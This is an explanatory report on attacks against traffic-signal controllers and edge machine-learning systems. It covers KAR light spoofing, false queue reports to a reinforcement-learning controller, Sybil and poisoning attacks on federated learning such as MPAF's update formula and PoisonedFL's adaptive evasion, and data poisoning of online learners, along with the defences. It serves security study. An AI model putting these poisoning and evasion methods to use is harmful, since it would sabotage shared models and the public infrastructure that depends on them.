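Since 2005, Dutch ambulances, fire engines, police cars and buses have used a short-range radio system called KAR to request a green light as they approach. Alwin Peppels, a security researcher, built a device that imitates the emergency services' transmitters and used it to turn a light from red to green remotely, without a valid credential. DutchNews.nl reported in *Ready, steady, hack* (2024), citing the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, that tens of thousands of traffic lights were vulnerable.

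Peppels presented the work at a conference in The Hague on 2 October 2024. According to heise online's *Netherlands likely to replace tens of thousands of traffic lights by 2030*, the method works over long distances and can affect several junctions at once. None of the reports mentions a stolen key or password. Peppels's device only had to imitate a transmitter, so the lights evidently did not authenticate the requests. It impersonated an ambulance, whereas the car in the I-SIG experiment sent false data under its own identity.

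No AI model was involved. The receiver at the junction acted on a request. The remedy is simple in principle, since each emergency vehicle could be given a key and receivers could ignore unsigned requests, but carrying it out is slow. heise online describes the replacement of the lights as a response to Peppels's discovery, but Security Management's *IT en OT living apart together*, an article in the Dutch trade press, reports that the authorities began phasing out KAR in 2016 and will finish in 2030. If that is right, the country had already decided to retire the system eight years before the demonstration, and the work will take 14 years in all. The vulnerable receivers are often in separate control boxes, so workers can replace them without dismantling the lights, but there are tens of thousands of junction installations to get through.

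DutchNews.nl reports that newer lights are not susceptible to this attack because they work differently. KAR's successor, Talking Traffic, connects traffic lights to the internet. NIPV, the Dutch public safety institute, explains in *Uitwerking gezamenlijke voorzieningen Talking Traffic voor hulpdiensten* that emergency vehicles taking part must report their position, speed and direction often enough, and that a cloud service passes these reports on. This is close to what I-SIG's cars do. An outsider should find it much harder to pose as an ambulance, but the lights will depend on the reported positions being true.

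Some Dutch traffic lights respond to apps on cyclists' phones, so that cyclists don't have to stop and press a button. Two other Dutch researchers, Wesley Neelen and Rik van Duijn, had already fed several of these systems an endless stream of simulated cyclists. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reported that the lights stayed green as much as possible, although there were hardly any real cyclists. The delay was probably small compared with the jams in the I-SIG simulation, but the demonstration confirms that invented road users can change real signals in Dutch cities.

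### False queues and a controller that learned its job

Neither I-SIG nor KAR uses a trained model, but researchers are now developing controllers that do, mostly through reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually learns a policy, which determines the action to take in each situation. For instance, a controller might learn to give a green light to a short queue on a busy road sooner than to a longer queue on a quiet one.

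Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, attacked such a controller in a simulation of a junction in Cologne. Every ten seconds the controller receives 16 numbers, namely the queue length in each of eight lanes and how long the first car in each has been waiting. It then chooses one of eight combinations of green lights. During training, its reward after each step was

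(fall in waiting time ÷ 200 seconds) + (fall in queue length ÷ 40 cars),

where the waiting time is that of the first car in each lane, added over all the lanes. If this total fell by 50 seconds and the queues by eight cars, the reward was 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45.

Cars waited 5.3 seconds on average under the trained controller, compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed timetable. When the attacker exaggerated the queues on one of the four roads, the average wait rose to 15.4 seconds with up to ten imaginary cars in each of that road's two lanes, and to 27.2 seconds with up to 20. This is an evasion attack, since the model had finished training.

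One controller might have been unusually easy to mislead, so Saleh and colleagues trained five more in the same way. With ten fake cars per lane, the average wait across these five rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. All five performed worse, though none as badly as the first controller, so 11.9 seconds is the better estimate of what a city might expect.

The attack delayed other drivers far more than it helped the attacker. With ten imaginary cars per lane, the wait on the attacker's own road fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the wait on the other three roads rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. The attacker's road had a green light 46% of the time before the attack and 66% during it. Someone might carry out this attack to get to work faster or to cause a jam.

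Saleh and colleagues also varied how much the attacker knew:

| Attacker's method | Average wait, up to 10 imaginary cars per lane | Average wait, up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Random exaggeration | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Calculated on an imitation of the controller | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Always report the longest queue allowed | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

To build the imitation, the attacker observed the queues on one road and the lights the controller chose, then trained a separate model to predict those choices. The model was right 79% of the time. Using it caused no more delay than always claiming the longest possible queue, but it let the attacker interfere less often and choose between causing general delay and speeding up one road. In another comparison, full access to the controller's weights caused little more delay than the imitation, with waits of 17.0 and 16.4 seconds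 respectively.

A copy of the model helps an attacker much less here than in an attack on a camera, because a queue length is a single number and anyone can guess that a longer queue will get more green time. Keeping the policy secret therefore does little to protect this kind of controller.

Saleh and colleagues also rebuilt the core of a 2025 attack by Liu and colleagues that injects false vehicle trajectories into a network of signals. At the Cologne junction, it produced waits of 15.2 and 27.7 seconds, almost the same as Saleh and colleagues' own method. Because they used a simplified, single-step version, this result is weak evidence of how well the original works across a network. A third method, based on 2024 work by Ren and colleagues, attacks only when the controller's choice is close. It found such moments in about 4% of decisions and caused no measurable delay. Saleh and colleagues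 acknowledge that it would need retuning for this junction.

The paper's conclusion that a single compromised vehicle is enough is overstated. Its attacker controls the queue figures for a whole road, which requires either a compromised device that reports those figures or several false identities that the system counts as separate cars. The researchers state elsewhere in the paper that they do not claim one authenticated car can appear as 10 or 20. The learned controller is safer here than I-SIG, whose method of estimating cars that send no messages let one vehicle with a genuine identity count as a long queue.

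Even the worst of these realistic attacks left cars waiting 28.4 seconds on average, ten seconds less than a fixed timetable did. If a city detected such an attack and switched the junction to the timetable as a precaution, drivers would wait longer than if it did nothing, though a better timetable might change that. Waits exceeded the timetable's, reaching an average of 56 seconds, only when the researchers let the attacker alter every input in any direction, including hiding real cars on other roads. A roadside attacker could not easily send such reports.

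### Checking the reports against the road

Since the sender is genuine, the city has to check whether the message is true. The cheapest way is to use the detectors that many junctions already have buried at the stop line, which register each car that passes over them. Chen and colleagues suggest using these to test the messages. In the example with 45 reported cars, a 40-second green should let about 20 through. If the detector counts four and then nothing, the queue was false, and the controller can end the green. Many conventional signals already change when no car has crossed a detector for a few seconds.

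A detector at the stop line shows that a message was false only after the green has begun, so a persistent attacker can still waste a few seconds in every cycle. Cameras can check for cars before they arrive, but they reliably locate cars only up to about 100 metres away, while radio messages reach the junction from 300 metres or more. An attacker can therefore place the fake car beyond the camera's range, like the car 295 metres back.

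Shen and colleagues extend the check beyond the camera with a rule about how people drive. The normal gap between two moving cars is roughly

gap = speed × reaction time + stopping distance.

At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a stopping distance of 7 metres, the gap between cars is 22 metres. The program starts from the cars that the camera can confirm and calculates where each following car should be. The further a car's reported position is from the calculated one, the higher its suspicion score. A car that reports standing still with an open road ahead also gets a high score, because it has no obvious reason to stop.

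Honest drivers also change lanes and brake for no visible reason, so the program doesn't flag a car just because it looks suspicious. It recalculates the signal plan without each of the five most suspicious cars in turn. If removing a car would greatly reduce the total delay, the program flags that car as a likely attacker.

In simulations of the two I-SIG attacks, this method detected at least 95% of the false reports while wrongly flagging 7% of honest cases. When all cars had radios, it detected every attack with no false alarms. When only a quarter had them, reducing the false alarm rate from 7% to 1% lowered the detection rate from 95.4% to 69.6%. Tripling the normal errors in the camera's measurements made little difference, because the false positions were usually more than 18 metres from where a real car would have been.

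The checks need little extra computing power. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, they took at most about 16 seconds. A stage of the signal plan lasts at least 22 seconds, so the program has about six seconds left to watch which cars without radios enter the camera's view. This short window raised the false-alarm rate by five percentage points in the worst case. Shen and colleagues give no price for cameras, but note that many junctions already have them to monitor traffic or catch drivers who run red lights.

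False alarms may be a bigger problem than the cost of equipment. The simulated junction made between 70 and 140 plans in 4,000 seconds, so a 7% false-alarm rate means roughly four to nine false alarms an hour. A city with 200 such junctions would have about 900 to 1,800 an hour. That is tolerable if the controller only leaves a flagged car out of one plan, since at worst one honest driver waits a little longer, but it is far too many if each alarm leads to a certificate being revoked. Shen and colleagues suggest combining evidence from several plans before identifying a culprit, which would help because an attacker has to keep lying to sustain a jam.

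Some of the false alarms were useful. A common cause was an honest driver who had stopped in an empty lane to merge into the queue next to it. I-SIG then filled the empty lane with nonexistent cars, as it does during an attack, so leaving out the driver's message improved the signal plan.

Neighbouring cars could check the stretch of road that cameras cannot reach. A car 250 metres from the junction can detect with its own sensors whether another car has really stopped behind it. Shen and colleagues mention an earlier system based on this idea but note that it needs new hardware or software in many cars. The city controls its own cameras, but it would depend on carmakers and owners for these changes. In 2018 the US government expected the radio unit alone to cost about 350 dollars per vehicle. Where few cars have radios, few could confirm what another car reports. An attacker with several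 valid identities could also have one false car confirm another.

These tests used attacks that the defenders already knew. An attacker who knows how the checks work can choose a less suspicious position, though the attack would probably cause less delay. An attacker can also evade a check that Saleh and colleagues propose for learned controllers but have not tested, which limits how fast a reported queue can grow. If cars arrive in a lane no faster than one every two seconds, its queue can grow by at most five in ten seconds, so a sudden jump of ten must be false. But an attacker who adds five imaginary cars every ten seconds stays within the limit and reaches 20 in 40 seconds.

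## Fake participants in shared training

When many edge nodes train a single model together, a false contribution from one node changes the model that all of them use, whereas a false report to a traffic light affects traffic at one junction.

The usual method for shared training is federated learning. Each device keeps its raw data and sends a server only its proposed changes to the model, and the server combines them. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) list Google's Gboard keyboard app, the Chinese bank WeBank and a group of pharmaceutical companies among the method's users.

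### One round of training

Suppose a hundred roadside cabinets each hold a copy of the ice-warning model and a winter of readings from their own road. They improve the model in rounds:

1. The server sends the current model to all the cabinets, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each cabinet trains its copy on its own readings, which shifts the model's weights a little.
3. The cabinet sends back its update, which is the difference between the new weights and the old ones.
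4. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the old model and starts the next round.

The most common rule, federated averaging, gives more influence to participants with more data:

new model = old model + (n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + … + nₖuₖ) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Here u₁ is the first cabinet's update, n₁ is the number of readings it trained on, and k is the number of cabinets in the round. If a cabinet with 3,000 readings sends +0.2 for one model weight and another with 1,000 readings sends −0.2, the weight rises by (600 − 200) ÷ 4,000 = 0.1.

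### What the server cannot check

Leaving the data on the devices protects privacy, which matters more for camera images than for road temperatures. But it also removes the best way to catch a false sender, because the server cannot compare raw readings from one road with those from the next. As Wingarz and colleagues note, a federated server cannot see the data behind an update. It receives a long list of numbers, which could come from an icy bridge, a faulty sensor or a program that made them up.

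The server can't confirm how much data a participant has. In *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*, Li, Zheng and colleagues describe an attack in which an authorised device claims to have data that does not exist. If 99 cabinets report 1,000 readings each and one falsely claims 99,000, its update makes up half the weighted average.

Some systems use secure aggregation, in which participants disguise their individual updates so that the server can calculate only the total. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, list this feature for four of nine industry platforms. Secure aggregation protects participants from a prying operator, but without further cryptography it also prevents the operator from discarding a suspicious update.

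An attacker who enrols under many names gains influence with each one. Wingarz and colleagues therefore call federated learning inherently vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

### Averages, limits and medians

Suppose a hundred genuine participants, all with the same amount of data, each send +1 for some weight, and ten fake ones each send −10. The genuine updates add up to +100 and the fake ones to −100, so the average is 0 and the weight doesn't change.

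The server could limit every update to size 1 before averaging. The fakes then contribute −10 in total, and the average is 90 ÷ 110, or about 0.82. The server could instead take the median, the middle value when all 110 are in order, which is still +1.

| How the server combines the updates | Ten fakes send −10 | Ten fakes send −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | −90 |
| Average after limiting each update to size 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
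| Median | +1 | +1 |

With a plain average, the number of fakes hardly matters, because one fake could send −100 and have the same effect as ten. If the size of each update is limited, the attacker has to enrol more participants, because each fake can then cancel only one genuine update. The median stays at +1 until there are as many fakes as genuine participants.

A real model has thousands or millions of weights. The server usually limits the size of each update as a whole, shrinking all its numbers in proportion if the update is too large. It takes the median separately for each weight. A third method, the trimmed mean, discards the few highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. Researchers call such methods robust averaging.

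### Why honest updates disagree

In practice, a hundred cabinets would never all send +1, because bridges freeze before other roads, some streets lie in shade all winter, and some cabinets have far fewer readings than others. If the genuine updates are instead spread evenly from −4 to +6, their average and median are still +1, but the defences work less well.

Ten fakes at the bottom of the list move its middle five places down, which lowers the median from 1 to about 0.5. Fakes that send −4 lower the median as much as fakes that send −10, and each −4 looks like the lowest of the honest updates. Trimming is no more effective, because a server that discards the ten lowest and ten highest values removes the ten fakes but also the ten highest honest updates, and the average of the rest is again about 0.5.

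The limit does harm even without an attacker. Limiting every update to size 1 shrinks 80 of the 100 honest ones and lowers their average from 1 to 0.2. A looser limit would preserve more of the honest updates but give the fake participants more influence.

Using the median can also remove the influence of a minority of cabinets. If 60 cabinets need no change to a weight and 40 cabinets on bridges need +5, the average is +2 but the median is 0, so the model learns nothing about bridges, where ice is most likely.

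How much these defences reduce accuracy depends on the method and the data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared the methods without an attack, using small photographs divided unevenly among 1,000 participants. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy. A size limit and a trimmed mean matched it, the median reached 84.2%, and Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, reached 46.9%. The median reduced accuracy more in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024), raising the error rate on shopping records from 8.7% to 16.7% even though the records were divided evenly.

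### An attack that needs only fake participants

Earlier attacks relied on hijacked genuine devices, and the attacker could learn from their data what normal updates looked like. Cao and Gong's 2022 attack, MPAF, needs only fake participants. The attacker sees the current model, because the server sends it to every participant it selects, but has no genuine data, can't see other participants' updates and doesn't know how the server combines updates.

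The attacker first fills a model of the same design with random weights, so that its answers are little better than guesses. In every round, each fake participant then sends

false update = λ × (random model − current model),

where λ is a large number, a million in most of the tests. If a weight is 0.3 in the current model and −0.5 in the random one, the fake sends −800,000. Every fake pulls towards the same bad model in every round, so their efforts add up. Two simpler attacks, sending random noise and reversing the last change to the model, did little damage against defences, probably because their effects cancelled out over time.

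Cao and Gong tested MPAF with 1,000 genuine participants on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and shopping records. With a plain average, ten fake participants were enough to reduce the model to guessing. With a trimmed mean, 100 fakes cut accuracy on the shopping records by 32%, and 250 cut it by 49%. The test favoured the defence, because the server was given the exact number of values to trim.

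Adding a size limit to the trimmed mean helped only partly. On the clothing pictures, accuracy was 85% with no attack and no limit. Under attack, it was 68% with the best limit found. A tighter limit blocked more of the attack but shrank so many honest updates that accuracy fell anyway.

MPAF was weaker against some other defences. Xie and colleagues, including Gong, found that more than 35% of the numbers in its updates changed sign from one round to the next, so much of its effect still cancelled out. Their own attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random direction for every weight and keeps it throughout training. The attacker can also adapt without knowing what defences the server uses, by checking whether the model has moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. If it hasn't, the server is probably filtering out the fake participants, so the attacker has them send smaller updates.

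The experiment used 1,200 genuine participants and 240 fakes, and the server chose a random tenth of them in each round. The table gives the share of handwritten digits that the model got wrong, which would be 90% if it guessed.

| Defence | No attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Size limit | 2.3% | 31.0% | 90.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
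| Median | 4.7% | 8.7% | 86.5% |
| Multi-Krum (averages only updates that lie close together) | 2.1% | 2.8% | 75.3% |
| FLTrust (favours updates that resemble the server's own) | 3.4% | 3.4% | 88.7% |

The FLTrust result matters for a city, which could easily collect a small set of trusted readings, calculate its own update from them and compare it with the updates it receives. FLTrust stopped MPAF but not PoisonedFL. But results varied with the data. On the shopping records, another defence, FLAME, kept the model's error rate under PoisonedFL to 28%, compared with 12% without an attack.

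### Imitating genuine updates

An attacker who can see honest participants' updates can make a false update that resembles them. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied such an attack in *Undermining Federated Learning Accuracy in EdgeIoT via Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*. In their setup, devices send updates by radio to a nearby server while a malicious participant with no training data listens. The attacker treats the overheard updates as points in a graph and links those that resemble one another. A neural network learns this pattern of links and produces an altered version, which the attacker combines with features of the genuine updates to make a false one. The false update is meant to increase the shared model's errors as much as possible while staying within a set distance of every genuine update.

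They simulated five genuine devices and two malicious ones for 100 rounds. Accuracy kept swinging between 50% and 70% on small photographs and between 50% and 80% on pictures of clothing. Li, Yuan and colleagues tested an earlier version of the attack on handwritten digits in *Exploring Adversarial Graph Autoencoders to Manipulate Federated Learning*. Accuracy reached 99.6% without an attacker and swung between 7.5% and 89.2% with one.

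In another run of the 2025 experiment, with three malicious devices, the false updates were closer to the shared model than the genuine ones were. A server that discarded the most distant updates would have removed genuine ones first.

The attack depends on overhearing the updates, though, and a listener would receive only encrypted data if the devices used TLS. Li, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that cryptography can prevent eavesdropping "to some extent" and cite research on deciphering encrypted messages, but an attacker who could routinely break TLS would have more profitable targets than a traffic model. A weak protocol does make edge AI easier to attack here, as Zhu and colleagues claim, but by exposing honest devices' messages rather than by admitting a false sender.

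Timing is another obstacle, because an attacker who needs the honest updates has to wait for the slowest of them and may miss the deadline for the round, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues point out. Two malicious devices out of seven is also a very large share.

### How many attackers are realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, made that last objection to the whole field. They found that studies of attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy typically assumed only 50 to 100 participants, all taking part in every round, with 20–50% of them hostile. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. They estimated that hardware would cost roughly $25 per device, which puts the total above $6 billion.

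They consider much smaller shares realistic: at most 0.1% of devices for an attacker who can corrupt only the data on a device, and 0.01% for one who breaks into the device and writes the update directly. They tested both kinds of attack on training that combines updates with a plain average and chooses a small random group of participants each round.

| Task | Accuracy with no attack | Corrupted data on 0.1% of devices | False updates from 0.01% of devices |
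|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

(The paper is inconsistent about the first row. Its results section puts the loss from false updates at about 2 points, not 10.)

A simple size limit kept the loss at these shares to about one point or less. Shejwalkar and colleagues also doubt that attackers would have a motive, because a team able to run such an attack on phones could use the same access to steal passwords or commit bank fraud.

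Selecting devices at random provides much of the protection. If 0.01% of devices are hostile and the server picks 50 at random, only about one round in 200 includes a hostile device. But Shejwalkar and colleagues say a production system may pick as many as 5,000, in which case about 39% of rounds would include at least one. They found that larger groups made false updates more damaging when the server simply averages the updates.

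Their measure of accuracy also favours the defender because it takes the best result from any round. This is reasonable if the operator keeps old copies of the model and can tell which is best, but it would miss a collapse in the last round. Cao and Gong raise this point, arguing that one hostile device can do serious damage if the server selects it near the end of training.

### The replies, and newer evidence

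Cao and Gong's main reply is that the 0.01% figure applies to hijacked devices, not fake ones. An attacker can instead simulate many Android phones on a single computer with free software. Shejwalkar and colleagues had excluded this possibility by assuming that production systems already block Sybil attacks. They wrote that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix its attestation before it deploys federated learning.

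The two sides therefore disagree more about who can enrol than about the mathematics. Houmansadr, who co-wrote the objection, later co-wrote *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024), which prices the two kinds of attacker in a hypothetical network of traffic cameras that jointly train a model to predict traffic. It assumes that criminals sell control of hijacked devices for $1 each and that only one device in 100 runs the right application. A fake participant then costs $1, and a compromised one, which has real data, costs $100.

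The next table shows the results when 20% of participants were hostile and the server used the median. The task was to sort photographs into ten categories, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Hostile participants | Assumed cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

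In the mixed attacks, an image generator used the compromised participants' real pictures to make similar ones for the fake participants. With only one compromised genuine device, the attack was nearly as harmful as it would have been with 200, at about an eightieth of the price. The prices are assumptions, but even if real prices were ten times higher, the mixed attack would cost only $2,500.

Mozaffari and colleagues accept that an attacker could not add fake participants on this scale to Gboard or Siri, which have protections against them. The researchers see more danger in systems built on other companies' software.

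A 2026 study by Chen, Zhao and colleagues partly supports the objection. They tested six backdoor attacks in a simulation of 100 participants with different data, computing power and connections, picking ten at random in each round. Attacks that had looked almost perfect in idealised tests became erratic. On one set of shopping records, an attack worked well at only one of the proportions of hostile participants tested, and it then reduced the model's ordinary accuracy so much that an operator would have noticed. Adding attackers did not always make an attack more effective. But several attacks on images and text still succeeded often.

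They also calculate that an attacker who wants at least four hostile participants among the ten, with 99% certainty, must control 71 of the 100. But few attackers need four in every round. If an attacker controls ten of the 100, about two rounds in three include at least one hostile participant, which is enough to ruin a plain average.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also surveyed 14 federated learning platforms and simulators. Of these, 11 listed no defence against poisoning, and most relied on plain averaging. The limit the researchers consider sufficient takes little computation, but these platforms do not appear to provide it as a standard protection.

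Other recent work still assumes large shares of hostile participants. *FIDELIS* (2025), which proposes a defence, uses 50 to 150 participants, with 25% hostile in one experiment and up to 45% in another. *XFED* (2026) includes a more realistic 10,000 participants, with 1% chosen per round, and attackers who don't coordinate. The attackers' effect grew as their share rose from 1% to 30%, but even 1% is 100 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for false updates. Chen, Zhao and colleagues criticise the field for inflated numbers but use 1–10% themselves.

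A city does not fit either side's assumptions. It might have 200 roadside cabinets rather than a billion phones, so one stolen cabinet would be 0.5% of the participants, 50 times the 0.01% limit. Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider small groups of banks or hospitals, and argue that contracts and professional IT staff make false updates unlikely there. A city's cabinets may have professional staff too, but they stand in the street, where someone could steal one.

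### The cost of enrolling a false device

The effort an attack takes is roughly the number of fake participants it needs multiplied by the effort of enrolling each one. Robust averaging increases the number needed, and control over enrolment makes each one harder to enrol.

If anyone can join by installing an app, an attacker can add fake participants with little effort. Mozaffari and colleagues calculate that an attacker needs 112 fakes to make up a tenth of a system with 1,000 genuine participants, and one computer might simulate many of them. If each device has its own key in a security chip, the attacker needs 112 physical devices instead. If those devices are cameras on poles, the attacker would have to steal 112 of them, and the city would notice. But a key that every device shares, such as the built-in one Lee found in a Flock camera, could make fakes easy to add again if the server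 accepts it as proof of identity.

Attestation also limits what a stolen device can do. If the server accepts updates only from devices that prove they are running the approved program, the attacker can no longer write −800,000 into an update, because the program calculates it. The attacker can only feed the program false readings. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests, even 1% of devices with corrupted data usually lowered accuracy by less than one point when the server used robust averaging. They also found that capping the amount of data each participant could contribute was a very effective defence. The cap depends on devices running unmodified software, because a fake participant can claim any amount. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the approved program may get around both attestation and the cap.

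A city has an advantage over a phone company because it knows how many cabinets it has installed. The server can refuse any device not on the city's list, and a technician can register each new device on site. If the public's phones take part, the city has no such list, but it could still admit newcomers slowly. At five a week, 112 fakes would need more than 22 weeks to enrol, which would give staff time to notice a group of newcomers that behave alike. The server could also give new participants' updates little weight for the first few months.

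These limits also affect genuine participants. Slow admission delays them, and a city that requires attestation has to exclude older phones that lack the necessary hardware. If the owners of these phones live or travel in different parts of the city from people with new phones, the model will be trained on less data from those areas.

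## Poisoning a model that learns from live data

A server in federated learning can weigh a false contribution against many honest ones, but an edge node that trains a model on its own has only its terminals' reports to learn from. Zhu and colleagues designed their 2023 attack for this situation, in the smart-city paper that also claims edge protocols are weak and terminals easy to impersonate. Four months earlier, the group tried a simpler attack on the same data in *Research on Data Poisoning Attack against Smart Grid Cyber–Physical System* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2023).

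### One small correction per batch

Both papers use the standard rule for updating an online learner after each batch:

new weights = old weights − α × slope

The slope measures how fast the squared error on the newest batch grows as a weight increases, so moving the weight in the direction opposite to the slope reduces the error. The learning rate, α, is a small number that sets the size of the step.

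Suppose the ice model has a single weight and predicts the road temperature in an hour by multiplying the present temperature by 0.9. At −2°C it predicts −1.8°C. An hour later the sensor reports the actual temperature, and the node corrects the weight. For a single reading, the slope is 2 × (prediction − outcome) × input. With α at 0.01, a true and a false outcome have these effects:

| Reported outcome | Prediction minus outcome | Slope | New weight | Next prediction at −2°C |
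|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2°C (true) | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.908 | −1.82°C |
| 6°C (false) | −7.8 | 31.2 | 0.588 | −1.18°C |

The false outcome moves the weight 39 times as far as the true one. If the road stays at −2°C, the weight takes 17 true readings to return to 0.9. If a tenth of all outcomes are false, the weight hovers around 0.6 instead, because the average reported outcome is then −1.2°C. In this example, one sensor supplies both the input and, an hour later, the correct answer, so a single terminal sending false data can falsify either.

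Researchers judge online learners by their regret:

regret = total error so far − total error of the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight

If a model's errors on three batches are 5, 3 and 2, and the best fixed weights would have had a total error of 6, the regret is 4. Low regret means that the model has learned almost as well as if it had seen all the data at once. A thoroughly poisoned model can still have low regret, because the best fixed weights are fitted to the same false readings.

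### An optimisation inside an optimisation

Training minimises the model's error. The attacker wants to choose false records so that this very process produces weights with a large error on honest data:

- Inner problem: find the weights that minimise the error on the previous batch plus the false records.
- Outer problem: choose the false records so that those weights give the largest possible error on the next batch.

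The outer problem takes a lot of computation because every change to a false record also changes the solution to the inner problem. The attacker shifts a record slightly in the direction that increases the error, retrains a copy of the model, tests the copy on the next batch and shifts the record again. Zhu and colleagues stop when the copy's error has stopped falling on the old batch and stopped rising on the new one.

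The attacker changes the inputs but not the recorded outcomes. Every altered value stays within the normal range for its sensor, so a simple range check would not reject it. This is called a grey-box attack because the attacker knows the type of model and how it learns, and can see the records in the node's memory, but does not know the weights. *Poisoning Attack against Online Regression Learning with Maximum Loss for Edge Intelligence* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2022) presented an earlier version in which the attacker knew everything about the model.

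### A memory that forgets

The attacker also has to decide which records to falsify, since some affect the model far more than others. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, calculate a record's effect by tracing it through each later update. For example, a change to Monday's reading alters Monday's weights, which alter the size of Tuesday's correction, and so on. To calculate how Monday's reading affects Friday's model, the attacker needs all the records in between.

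A node with little memory may not have them. In the smart-city experiment, each new batch completely overwrites the last one in the cache, the part of memory that holds recent records. This breaks the chain and means that each false record can be shifted only once before its batch disappears.

Zhu and colleagues get round both problems with a small separate store they call a rehearsal buffer. The attacker saves the most influential record from each batch, along with the model's weights at that moment. When the next batch arrives, the attacker ranks the saved records alongside the new ones and, if the buffer is full, replaces the least influential. The attacker can then shift the saved records again with every batch. Once they are ready, the attacker inserts them one at a time into the stream that the model learns from.

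With the buffer, the attack chose 89–96% of the records that it would have chosen with access to the full history. But the buffers in this test were fairly large. They held 2,300, 3,100 or 4,700 of the 9,568 records, which is from about a quarter to almost half of the data.

The whole dataset would also have fitted on the board. Each of the 9,568 records contains five numbers, so at eight bytes per number the dataset takes up about 0.4 MB, or 0.15% of the board's 256 MB. An attacker outside the node could copy each batch to a laptop before the node overwrote it. The buffer is useful mainly to an intruder who has to run the attack on the node itself, as the experiment did. An intruder with that much access might be able to change the weights directly.

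### The power-plant experiment

The researchers used public data from one power plant to represent a smart city. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Combined Cycle Power Plant* (2014) contains hourly averages from 2006 to 2011, when the plant was running at full load. A linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, estimates the plant's electrical output from the air temperature, air pressure, humidity and exhaust vacuum. The attack ran on a small board with a 1.2 GHz processor and altered 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the records.

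The researchers compared the new attack with two earlier attacks. The first works offline, with access to the whole dataset, and alters randomly chosen records. The second, Wang and Chaudhuri's incremental attack, always alters the record with the greatest influence.

Zhu and colleagues report mean squared error on data rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The megawatt figures below are this report's own calculations from their results. The plant's output ranged from 420.26 to 495.76 MW, so the typical error in megawatts is 75.5 times the square root of the mean squared error.

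| Share of records altered | Offline attack | Incremental attack | Attack with rehearsal buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0035 (4.5 MW) | 0.0035 (4.5 MW) | 0.0035 (4.5 MW) |
| 5% | 0.017 (9.8 MW) | 0.006 (5.8 MW) | 0.019 (10.4 MW) |
| 10% | 0.024 (11.7 MW) | 0.015 (9.2 MW) | 0.031 (13.3 MW) |
| 15% | 0.036 (14.3 MW) | 0.021 (10.9 MW) | 0.040 (15.1 MW) |
| 20% | 0.043 (15.7 MW) | 0.029 (12.9 MW) | 0.052 (17.2 MW) |

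The new attack did the most damage at every level, but its lead over the offline attack was at most 1.6 MW. The results table gives one figure per setting, with no range across repeated runs, so some of that lead could be chance. The lead over the incremental attack is much clearer, especially at 5%, where the incremental attack barely affected the model.

The claim about speed is weaker. Zhu and colleagues write that their attack does the most damage in the least time, but their times for altering 5%, 10% and 15% of the records are a quarter, half and three quarters of the time for 20%, to the last decimal place. This suggests that they calculated these times instead of measuring them. The times for 20%, 17.372636 seconds for the new attack and 34.713239 for the offline one, also appear in the smart-grid paper, where they are reported for a different attack. Even if the times are correct,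 they contradict the claim, because at 20% the new attack took 22.5 seconds including the selection of records, and the incremental attack took 14.7. A few seconds would make little difference anyway when a new record arrives once an hour.

In the smart-grid paper, Zhu and colleagues tested two versions of a simpler selection method, which picks the records where the model's error is greatest. Altering scattered records one by one raised the error to 0.050 at 20% and took 34.0 seconds. Altering runs of consecutive records, which is closer to what someone who controls a sensor for a few days could do, took 12.1 seconds and raised the error to only 0.025.

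### Seventeen megawatts and the 5% limit

In the smart-grid paper, Zhu and colleagues write that errors in predicted electricity normally have to stay within 5% for safety, and that their attack exceeded this limit. They base this on a graph of rescaled values, where even the clean model has a typical error of about 6% of the range.

The attack looks less severe in megawatts. At the middle of the plant's range, 458 MW, the 5% limit is about 23 MW. The typical error with 20% of the records altered is 17 MW, or 3.8%. The graph marks the largest errors, though, and some of those probably exceed the limit. If the errors followed a bell curve, about 18% of predictions would be wrong by more than 23 MW at the highest level of poisoning, about 3% at the lowest, and practically none without an attack.

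A typical error of 17 MW is also worse for this model than 3.8% sounds, because the plant's output always stays within 38 MW of the middle of its range. Guessing 458 MW every hour would therefore never be wrong by more than 38 MW, and the model may be little better than that guess.

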